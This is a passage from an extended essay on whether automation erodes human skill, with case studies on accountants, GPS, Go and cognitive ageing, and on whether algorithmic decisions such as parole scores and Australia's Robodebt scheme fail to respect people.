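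### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm that kept accounts for other companies and gave up the software that handled their fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that a company uses for years. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its life, but under Finnish rules the amount it deducts in a given year can differ between its accounts and its taxes. Suppose it deducts €10,000 in its accounts and €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record and track the €15,000 difference, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is very hard to trace.

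The 2018 paper says the firm used the software for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed history of the same firm and says it used the software for seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The software calculated the deductions, kept up with changes in the law and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. Before 2008, the accountants had done much of this work by hand.

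As a precaution, the firm appointed one accountant as "key user", who went to outside training and taught the others. But it only encouraged the others to attend outside training, and it never tested what they knew. One accountant recalled losing interest during the internal sessions because the software already handled the new rules. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they began to send them off unchecked. When the tax office had a question, one of them copied and pasted the answer the software suggested.

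In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. When asked what the new system should do, the accountants could not give a full answer because they did not know everything the old one had done. The old software had recorded the differences between accounts and tax, but according to one accountant, somebody dismissed this function as a "luxury feature" and left it out. The key user, unhappy about the change, left the firm soon afterwards.

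Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences, and the firm had to pay consultants from the old software's supplier to trace them. The accountants then retaught themselves the work. They copied the old program's forms into Excel to reconstruct its method, studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

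The accountants lacked manual skills for different reasons. One had managed fixed assets by hand before 2008 and had forgotten how. Another had started this work at about the time the software arrived and had never fully learned to do it by hand. The key user had forgotten nothing, but the firm lost that person's knowledge when they resigned. The software supplier held most of the rest, and the firm had ended that contract. By then the firm no longer knew enough about its own work to specify a replacement system, so the remaining staff could not have reliably told a manager whether the new one was adequate.

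This evidence comes from people's memories. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, starting about a year after the change, and only four of the 16 had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the seven years, and there was no similar firm to compare them with. Some of the trouble would have come with any change of system, since the new one left more work to do by hand. The missing records are stronger evidence than what the accountants said about their own skills, because outsiders noticed the errors.

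### Drivers and satellite navigation

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who regularly drove in Montreal. They used interviews to estimate each person's lifetime hours of satellite navigation (GPS) use, then had them search for objects in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, people learned which paths led to an object and then saw the same paths in new pairs. Those who had learned where a path lay in relation to the landmarks could still choose correctly, while those who had learned a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids" tended to go wrong.

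People who had used GPS more noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew poorer maps of the maze (−0.22). Both relationships are weak, and a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with eleven measures of navigation, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. But they used a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the expected direction. In a group of 50, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or stronger to be significant on an ordinary two-sided test, and none of the correlations with lifetime GPS use were.

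The study is often cited for its follow-up, which included only 13 people. The researchers had not planned it, and about three years later many of the participants had moved away or were unreachable. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52). Their scores also fell further on the second of two trials with the new pairs of paths (−0.68, with a plausible range from −0.91 to −0.10), but GPS use was unrelated to the change on the first trial (0.05). In the full group of 50, by contrast, lifetime GPS use was related to scores on the first trial and not the second.

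Poor navigators may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this unlikely because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse on the second trial. A bad navigator who doesn't know it could still have come to rely on GPS after getting lost a few times. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

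*How is GPS used?* cites several other studies that link dependence on GPS to difficulty in learning the layout of new places. In some of these studies, dependent users were also more anxious about finding their way, which could easily be a reason to use GPS. There is better evidence that people learn a particular route less well when they use GPS. In an experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people who walked a route with GPS remembered it less well than people who walked it unaided after a guide had shown them the way once. But people can fail to learn a route without becoming worse at navigation.

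### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players improved after computers overtook them. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. Lee said the match "made me realize that I must study Go more".

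Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it would have chosen. If those chances were 52% and 55%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

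The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. Before the superhuman programs, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so small improvements add up.

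Shin and colleagues give good reasons to think that memorising the programs' favourite moves without understanding them explains at most part of the players' improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer follow any earlier sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

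The change reached every professional at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that improved professional play after 2016 would look like an effect of AI. Shin and colleagues did not record how much each player trained with a program, and they leave open whether trying new moves caused the improvement. KataGo may also rate moves in its own style more highly, so a player who adopted that style could get a higher score without winning more games against people. Still, such a sudden change after decades of little progress is hard to explain without the programs.

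### Calculators and older people's use of technology

Students' mathematical skills improved on average in the classroom studies of calculators mentioned earlier, which also counts against a general rule that tools weaken skills. But those students were still being taught mathematics, and an average can hide a loss in one skill, such as long division on paper. The studies also do not show what happens to adults who have not done a sum by hand for twenty years.

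The largest body of evidence is the least relevant to judgement. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 people over 50, with an average age of about 69. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet were less likely to have cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). If 20% of non-users were impaired, that ratio would mean about 10% of users were too. In studies that followed people for about six years on average, users also had a lower rate of cognitive decline (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.66 to 0.84).

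One problem is that people whose memory is failing may give up their computers or never learn to use one. *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* cites earlier research in which cognitive abilities predicted which older adults took up technology. Benge and Scullin found that the association remained after they allowed for education, income and health, but not every study measured these. In their summary for policymakers, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), they count 15 studies that controlled for socioeconomic status and 22 for health. They also write there that technology "likely supports cognitive health", a stronger claim than in their original paper, where they say that the direction of cause still needs testing.

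Even if technology does protect the ageing brain, that is weak evidence about whether algorithms weaken judgement. About three-quarters of the studies used scores on cognitive tests, and the rest used diagnoses of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. A recruiter could pass every such test and still be unable to pick a good accountant without software. The technology also differed, because the studies counted any everyday use of a computer or phone. Emailing friends and looking up train times give people more to think about, whereas a recruiter who accepts a ranked list thinks less than before.

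### Practice, reasons and feedback

The clearest difference between the Go players and the accountants is that the Go players kept practising unaided. They may study with a program at home, but they have to choose their own moves in a tournament, whereas the accountants stopped doing the calculations altogether. But practice can't be the whole explanation. The Polish colonoscopy doctors also kept working without AI on some days, and their unaided detection may still have declined. The pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill with very little practice, so some skills seem to need much less practice than others.

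Being able to see a program's reasons seems to matter less than one might expect. The accounting software could show how it had reached each figure, but the accountants hardly ever looked. A Go program gives moves and estimated chances of winning, with no reasons in words. A player who wonders why a move is bad can still try it, see how the program replies and compare the result with other moves. The Go players had a strong motive to do this because their careers depended on what they could do alone. For the accountants, understanding a figure made no difference to the report they sent.

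Feedback may explain more. A Go player who makes bad decisions loses games. When the accountants' software filed a correct report, the tax office had no complaints, and the accountants took this as a sign that all was well. This was good evidence that the software worked, but it didn't show whether they could still do the job themselves. Drivers who follow GPS likewise reach their destination whether or not they could have found it alone. A recruiter whose software picks good accountants also gets no feedback on their own judgement, and may get worse at choosing candidates while feeling more competent every year.

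These cases cannot show which difference matters most, because the Go players and the accountants differed in several ways at once. The Go players practised unaided, could explore the program's choices, got prompt feedback and had a strong motive to learn. The accountants had almost none of these advantages, apart from explanations they did not read. An accounting firm could learn more by randomly assigning its staff to three groups. One would prepare a client's tax report by hand every few months, another would have to read the software's explanations, and the third would carry on as usual. After a year or two, everyone would prepare the same report without the software.

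## The argument that algorithms treat people as inputs

The evidence so far is mostly about people like the recruiter. The applicant who lost points for the three years she spent looking after her father has a separate complaint. Some of the experts whom Pew canvassed in 2016 expressed it by calling people "inputs", but that word covers at least four complaints:

- The company used her merely as a means to profit.
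- It judged her by what similar people had done.
- Nobody who understood what was at stake for her took responsibility for the decision.
- She could not explain herself or get an answer.

These objections call for different remedies, and some apply equally to a clerk following a rule book, but critics often treat them as one.

All of them are usually called dehumanisation. *Algorithms and dehumanization* (Schultz, Seele and colleagues, 2024) draws on a review of 180 articles to define algorithmic dehumanisation as using algorithms and data in a way that treats people, intentionally or not, as "less than fully human" and so violates human rights such as liberty, equality and dignity. Under this definition, a company cannot excuse itself by saying it meant no harm. But the definition does not help much with a disputed case, because people who disagree about whether the rejection wronged the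 applicant will also disagree about whether it treated her as less than fully human.

Fritts and Cabrera (2021), in *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem*, distinguish two senses of "dehumanise". The more familiar sense is to think of people as subhuman, as the Nazis did, which is always wrong. Software that sorts CVs does not do this. When hiring managers worry that it will dehumanise recruitment, they mean that a human will no longer be involved. That is not wrong in itself, since nobody objects when a robot vacuums the floor. A critic therefore has to explain why it is wrong to leave the human out of hiring decisions.

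### One hundred prisoners

A hypothetical parole case helps clarify each complaint. Suppose a parole board is deciding whether to release 100 prisoners before the end of their sentences. Their profiles, which record age, offence and number of earlier convictions, are identical. If released, 30 will commit another crime and 70 will not. A program gives each prisoner a 30% risk of reoffending, and nothing in the profiles distinguishes the 30 from the 70.

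If the board refuses parole to all 100, it prevents the crimes of 30 people by holding 70 who would have committed none. If it releases all 100, those 70 go free, but the other 30 commit crimes. The board cannot tell from the score which is better, because that depends on how serious the crimes would be and how much longer the prisoners would stay in prison.

An official with twenty years' experience could read the same files without the program, recall roughly how many such prisoners returned to prison, arrive at 30% and refuse parole to everyone. The same 70 people would stay in prison for the same reason. A critic who thinks the program wronged them but the official did not must therefore point to something other than the estimate or the outcome. Banning programs would not end prediction either. Geddes observes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that decisions on pre-trial detention,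 sentencing and parole all require predicting what someone will do.

### Using people merely as a means

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". He did not forbid people to use one another. A diner uses a waiter to get a meal, and the waiter uses the diner to get a tip. The rule forbids using people merely as means, and applied to hiring it gives this argument:

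1. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means.
2. A company that scores applicants only to raise its profits uses them merely as a means.
3. So the company wrongs the applicants.

Kant's own example was a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The lender cannot agree to this treatment, because he does not know what is happening. Kleingeld's (2020) reading of Kant gives the second premise its best defence. On this reading, we use a person merely as a means unless we make the use conditional, as a matter of principle, on their actual consent to it. The applicant chose to apply for a job, but if the company let her believe that a recruiter would read her application, she did not consent to rejection by a program, and the company would probably not have switched the program off if she had objected.

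However, the company may not have used the rejected applicant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The usher has treated the spectator as an obstacle but arguably has not used her, because her presence did nothing to help. By that standard, the company did not use the applicant either, since it would have been no worse off if she had never applied. The parole board likewise gains nothing from the presence of the prisoners it keeps in prison.

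The past applicants and prisoners whose records went into building the program, probably without anyone asking them, have the strongest claim that someone used them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using the person.

Kant also required us to treat people as ends, and he thought we could fail to do so without using them, for instance by showing them contempt. The applicant could therefore say that the company failed to treat her as an end, but she would then have to say what it should have done instead. The obvious answers repeat the other three complaints, that the company should have looked at her own case, had someone take responsibility for the decision or let her explain the gap.

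The complaint that people are treated as mere means is about what an organisation wants from them, so it applies to paper forms as much as to software. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article by the philosopher Susienka in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, describes a bank whose credit software is designed to avoid risky borrowers even if it also turns away people who would have repaid. A branch manager fifty years ago could have followed the same policy with a rule of thumb. A selfish motive also may not be enough to make the treatment wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee, but pays for the coffee and does her no wrong. A company that cares only about profit might similarly treat every applicant properly for fear of lawsuits.

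### Judging people by what others did

The complaint about statistics starts from what a risk score is:

1. When a decision seriously affects people, they have a right to treatment as individuals.
2. A risk score reports how often people with similar records reoffended.
3. A board that decides by the score does not treat the prisoner as an individual.
4. So it violates the prisoner's right.

Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, bases the argument on German constitutional law, whose "object formula" forbids the state to make a human being a mere object of its actions. Orwat argues that a "prediction" about someone usually just assigns them to a category, often one that developers built from data about other people. Susienka makes a similar point: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing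 Criminal Law*, warns that risk tools are changing the subject of criminal law from an autonomous individual to "merely a predicted object".

But the official who relies on memory also judges the prisoner by what similar people have done, and probably less accurately than an algorithm would. Officials are more likely to hear about released prisoners who return to prison than about those who find work, so they may overestimate how many return. Orwat accepts that generalising about people is ethically problematic whether a human or an algorithm does it. The German court ruled that the state may not forcibly catalogue a person's whole personality in 1969, long before machine learning was used to sort job applicants.

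Susienka also goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If 3% of one group of prisoners reoffended and 30% of another, a board would be reckless to ignore the difference. A right against all generalisation would also rule out age limits for pilots and almost any other rule that saves officials from investigating everyone.

A better version of the complaint objects only to some generalisations. Orwat describes a test by the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, under which the decision-maker must give proper weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how someone has used their freedom to shape their own life, and must not belittle that person's ability to make their own choices. A risk score based partly on a prisoner's training courses and conduct in prison could satisfy both conditions, since a 30% risk does not imply that he is unable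 to choose. An official who considers only the prisoner's age and offence would fail the first condition.

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, also denies that the right to be treated as an individual forbids statistical prediction. In her view, the right entitles people to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. They must therefore be able to anticipate which variables officials will use as predictors, and to avoid them by acting differently. Suppose the 100 prisoners' profile had instead recorded missed appointments during an earlier release. The prisoners could have kept those appointments, but they could have done nothing about a profile that recorded their fathers' imprisonment. On Jorgensen's argument, officials could use only the first profile, even if the risk were 30% in both cases.

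Some real tools seem to fail this test. According to Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, factors such as parental neglect, domestic violence, financial stress and the criminality of friends or family can raise a risk score. Developers and users do not widely publicise these factors. Dancy argues that algorithms may in this way treat people as predestined to commit crime. An official who distrusts anyone from a certain housing estate makes the same mistake, and the prisoner may find that prejudice as hard to discover as a secret variable.

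Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, draws on Jorgensen but reaches a stricter conclusion. She argues that no improvement in fairness or accuracy can justify punishment based on prediction, because such punishment conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish people only if they deserve it and no more than they deserve. The argument is strongest against a judge who adds two years to a sentence because of a score. It is weaker against a parole board, because a prisoner denied parole serves only the sentence the court has already imposed. But where most prisoners get parole halfway through their sentences, those who are denied it may reasonably see the refusal as extra punishment.

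Another approach is to ask how much care a decision needs. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) starts from the fact that every rule has exceptions, and proposes judging a data-driven rule by how far it is tailored to the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it may do. By these standards, the 30% score is a poor reason to keep anyone in prison for another two years, because the profile has only three items, most of the people it describes will not reoffend, and two years in prison is a serious harm. The same would be true if the figure had come from the official's memory.

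The obvious remedy is to find out more about each person, but some of that information may be private. To treat the applicant as an individual, the company would have needed to know about her father's illness, which she may not have wanted to tell a stranger. Orwat calls this a dilemma and thinks people should control such data themselves. An optional box on the application form would be a modest start, as long as the program or the recruiter took account of what applicants wrote in it.

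The careful version of the complaint is against hidden or unavoidable predictors. It applies to many algorithms, because a trained model can use hundreds of undisclosed variables, but also to some officials. It does not apply to a short, published scoring rule based on people's choices.

### Nobody takes responsibility

Susienka gives the best defence of the complaint that nobody takes responsibility. She is concerned with grave decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. Her argument can be set out like this:

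1. People who face such a decision are entitled to recognition respect, the respect that everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.
2. Recognition respect requires a moral agent to endorse this judgement for this person, aware of what it will mean for that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. A program cannot do this.
4. So a judge or doctor who hands the decision to a program fails to respect the person, even if the program decides correctly.

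Susienka supports the third premise by arguing that AI lacks self-consciousness, emotions and the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for one another. Her objection would remain even if a court could punish the software company for every error, because it is not mainly about whom to blame for mistakes.

Of the four complaints, only this one is directed at algorithms as such. The parole official, unlike the program, can decide that a 30% risk is too high to release this prisoner, sign the refusal and tell him so. But the official must also have some awareness of what the refusal means for the prisoner. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person should not leave us cold, and an official who refuses forty prisoners in a morning and remembers none of them has not met that standard. Bureaucracies processed people as files long before they had computers, and many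 of their clerks presumably felt very little about each file. Weizenbaum made a similar point about surgeons.

The complaint also does not rule out every use of a score. An official could read the 30%, meet the prisoner, think about what two more years would do to him and then make a decision that is fully their own. Susienka doubts that this would happen often, because people under pressure to be efficient tend to defer to the program. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for a system they only partly control. The trial in Dane County gives some grounds for optimism, since the judge often departed from the printout. But the worry about skill applies here too, because an official who can no longer assess a prisoner without the score has no independent basis for endorsing the result.

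Susienka thinks that handing over a decision also harms the person who hands it over. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence in person may start to question whether the law is right, while one who reports a program's output has less occasion to. This resembles Vallor's argument about moral deskilling, although Susienka presents the harm as a loss of dignity as well as ability.

People care whether someone agonised over a decision, even though a critic could reply that the prisoner gets the same letter either way. A family may want to know that the doctor who advised ending treatment had thought hard about their mother, even if more thought would have changed nothing. Experiments can show whether people feel this loss, but not whether they are right to mind. Susienka's argument will probably not persuade someone who would prefer the more accurate decision. She allows for that preference,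 accepting that people from groups that courts have treated unfairly may want an AI judge, and she does not think that anyone should stop them. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. Her argument therefore identifies a drawback of automation without giving a reason to forbid it everywhere.

The argument applies less clearly to hiring, since a recruiter has no existing duty of care to a stranger who sends in a CV. Fritts and Cabrera argue that employers and applicants do have a relationship with its own expectations about how to behave and what to disclose, and that algorithms may damage it. They imagine a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. The judges go home before her turn and leave an algorithm to analyse film of her dancing, along with data about her family's health. Even if she gets the job, she may find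 the victory hollow because her dancing did not move anyone.

Fritts and Cabrera trace the problem to "artificial values", an idea they take from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's criticism of Twitter. Human judges weigh grace against earnestness in ways they could never fully explain. An algorithm applies values that its programmer supplied, which are more precise than human values. This describes a points-based scoring rule well, whether a computer or a clerk adds up the points, but it fits newer software less well. Nobody can say exactly how a large language model weighs one quality against another, so if opacity were what made human judgement valuable, a chatbot's judgement would be valuable too. The program's values would still come from someone else, but a recruiter who follows company policy also applies someone else's values.

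Their suggested compromise, limiting algorithms to the screening stage, would not have helped the applicant with the three-year gap, because the program rejected her at that stage.

### No chance to answer

The complaint about hearings is the oldest of the four in law. Its best defender is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, and the argument runs as follows:

1. People have their own view of how a rule applies to them, and are able to explain it.
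2. To respect them, an institution must listen to that view and respond to it with reasons.
3. An automatic refusal does neither.
4. So an automatic refusal fails to respect them.

Waldron (2009), in *Dignity and Rank*, argues that dignity once meant the high standing of nobles and office-holders, and that modern law tries to give that standing to everyone, partly through hearings. In a hearing, both sides present evidence and challenge each other's, and the tribunal has to answer their arguments when it explains its decision. A hearing respects people "as beings capable of explaining themselves" by asking for their point of view, which officials don't need to do when they deal with a rabid animal or a dilapidated house.

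Here the official who relies on memory does no better than the program. If he refuses parole from the file alone, none of the 100 prisoners has had a chance to say anything. If the board uses the program's score but also meets each prisoner, listens and gives reasons, the complaint is largely answered. The complaint therefore applies to any rule that an institution uses without a hearing. Orwat cites two German legal scholars, Martini and Nink, who think automated decisions by public authorities threaten dignity only in this respect. They argue that imposing a burden on someone without an adequate chance to contest it turns the person into an object, but analysing their data does not.

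A hearing is worth little if it cannot change the result, as when a prisoner tells the board that his brother has offered him a room and a job, but the board has to follow a score that ignores both. The prisoner also needs to know what he is arguing against. Waldron notes that law mostly works by letting people apply published rules to their own conduct, and quotes the legal theorist Lon Fuller's view that judging people by unpublished laws is an affront to their dignity. A secret risk factor is much like an unpublished law, which gives a second reason for Jorgensen's demand for predictable variables.

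Software might one day provide the hearing itself. A chatbot can already ask a prisoner for his side of the story and reply to each point at any hour. But if its stated reasons are not the real reasons for the decision, nobody has considered his argument. The same problem arises when officials invent reasons after deciding. Someone who accepts Susienka's argument will think a chatbot cannot give a real hearing, however well it reasons, while someone who mainly wants the prisoner's argument to affect the outcome could accept a chatbot if it were shown that his argument did so.

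Hearings can also be unfair. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out that individual appeals may increase the number of errors, for example if wealthy parents persuade officials to raise low grades that were correct. Suppose 20 of the 100 prisoners can afford good lawyers, and the board releases all 20. If having a good lawyer is unrelated to risk, about 6 of them will reoffend and 14 will not. A lottery would have produced the same result without favouring the rich. Psyche therefore recommends reviewing the whole system's performance as well as individual cases. That would catch a program that generally penalises carers, but it would not give the applicant an answer. Waldron could reply that hearings are valuable for more than their accuracy, though a right that only some people can afford to use does not give everyone the standing of a noble.

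Employers would also struggle to find the time, since a fifteen-minute conversation with each of 400 applicants would take 100 hours. Few companies held such conversations before they had software, so the applicant has lost something smaller. A recruiter who read her covering letter would at least have seen the sentence about her father.

### Would a more accurate score respect people more?

Defenders of algorithms can point out that human officials get tired, have favourites and discriminate. Fritts and Cabrera concede that the capacity that lets judges be moved by a dancer also leaves them open to prejudice. In a second version of their example, each judge has had a bad experience with someone who looks vaguely like the dancer, and the same performance does not move them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that, where automation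 has flaws, we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Huq accepts that algorithms may do some tasks less well than people.

The parole example shows why accuracy can be a form of respect. Suppose a better program uses more information to divide the 100 prisoners into two groups.

| Group | Prisoners | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk (10%) | 50 | 5 | 45 |
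| Higher risk (50%) | 50 | 25 | 25 |

If the board now refuses parole only to the higher-risk group, it holds 25 people who would not have reoffended, compared with 70 before. The other 45 go home because the program distinguished them from people whom the official had treated as identical to them. However, five of the people released commit crimes. Using more data gave the 45 more individual treatment, which is what critics of statistical decisions ask for.

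But it matters where the extra information came from. If the program divided the prisoners by how they had behaved in prison, those in the higher-risk group could have avoided it by behaving differently. If it divided them by whether their parents had neglected them, the table would look the same, but the 25 would have stayed in prison because of what someone else did to them as children. The more accurate program would then be worse than the cruder one by Jorgensen's standard. Love (2026) argues more broadly in *The algorithmic other* that AI systems translate old social hierarchies into categories for predicting and controlling people, so removing bias from the systems is not enough.

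Accuracy also depends on what the program predicts. Dancy points out that risk tools rely on stand-ins for criminal behaviour, such as arrest or conviction. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, two people, one from each, who behave identically may have different chances of arrest. A program could predict those chances perfectly and still be wrong about how the two people will behave.

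Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a more basic objection to comparing error rates. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. A parole board may want to know whether a prisoner understands what he did, or whether he has earned another chance. A program trained on arrest records estimates only how likely he is to be arrested again. Even if its estimates are more accurate than an official's, that does not show it would be better at the board's job. But this objection applies only if the board really considers the wider questions. If the official reads the file, puts the risk at about 30% and refuses parole, the board was already deciding on the narrower one.

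## Documented cases and the right to a human decision

The parole board was hypothetical, but courts, auditors and public inquiries have reconstructed several real algorithmic decisions in detail. These cases help show whether people suffered because of the algorithm, the policy behind it, or the loss of anyone who could listen to them. They also give some idea of whether staff had lost the ability to judge a case or only the authority to do so.

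### Robodebt in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits with a largely automated process that became known as Robodebt. The department compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported to Centrelink, its benefits service. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for a longer period, so the system divided that total evenly between the fortnights, a method called income averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) pointed out that many people on benefits have casual or occasional work, so their average is unlikely to match their income in any given fortnight.

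Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. In this invented example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. She claims only while out of work and truthfully reports no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
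| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | $75 |

The system calculates that she received $425 too much in each of thirteen fortnights, or $5,525 in total. A 10% "recovery fee" brings the debt to $6,077.50. She actually owes nothing. The result is wrong even though the tax office had her correct total of $26,000 and the computer divided it correctly.

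The result depends on the dates the employer gave. If the tax office had known that she left halfway through the year, the system would have put $2,000 in each of the first thirteen fortnights and found no overpayment. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, describes a real case of this kind. Ms H left a job in November 2010 and told Centrelink this when she claimed, but the tax office's records showed her working there for the whole financial year. She received a demand for $5,874.53, which the department later cut to zero. Correct dates don't help people whose hours vary, such as Mr S, a casual security guard. He confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was the right annual total, and received a debt of $3,777.43, which also turned out to be zero.

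The department had averaged people's income before, but only as a last resort. Its compliance officers used to investigate about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches found each year. They asked people for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. In July 2015 the department stopped asking employers and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The online system started a year later. Until then, officers worked through 100,000 cases and manually averaged the income of anyone who did not reply or gave incomplete answers.

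The policy therefore came before the software, and human officials could apply it just as wrongly. With the software, the department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as under the old process. Under the interim process, as Glenn noted, everyone who responded had spoken to an officer "capable of listening to explanations, making judgements". The online system removed that conversation, and its first letters did not even include the compliance team's phone number.

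### Could the staff still judge?

When Ms D, a Centrelink claimant, handed in her payslips, a specialist recalculated her debt and cut it from $2,203.24 to $332.21. The public inquiry that followed, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that the department consult frontline staff when it designs new programs, and some of those staff had seen the problem early. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's allegation that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims as incorrect, but the commission thought that by later introducing a manual check, the department had tacitly confirmed some of the staff's concerns.

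These officers had lost authority rather than skill, but others may never have had the skill. The officer who first reassessed Ms H's debt wrongly decided that she had worked the whole year, and Glenn found that staff at service centres did not always know how the system worked. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the department dealt with the demand by hiring short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise. These staff had not acquired the skill in the first place, as much because of hurried recruitment as because of automation.

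Glenn's investigation was too reassuring about the system's accuracy. Glenn observed that about 20% of people who explained a mismatch owed nothing, much the same as under the manual process. But this figure leaves out people who never replied and were given a false debt. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter. The Royal Commission concluded that, if the pilot's results were repeated at full scale, 60% of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

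Officials had also withheld information from the Ombudsman. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the other had misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

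### What Robodebt cost

According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using income averaging to calculate debts might be unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about $112 million, and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

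The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. In June 2026 Beach, another Federal Court judge, set aside the first settlement and approved a new one of up to $548.5 million on top of the money already paid. Most of those eligible can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask to have someone assess their case individually, which may mean waiting until July 2028. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt claims, and the settlement covers people close to the dead who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

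### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two disagreed. If someone did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud, and the agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Claimants who sued said MiDAS also spread wages evenly over a three-month period, which is the same error as in Robodebt.

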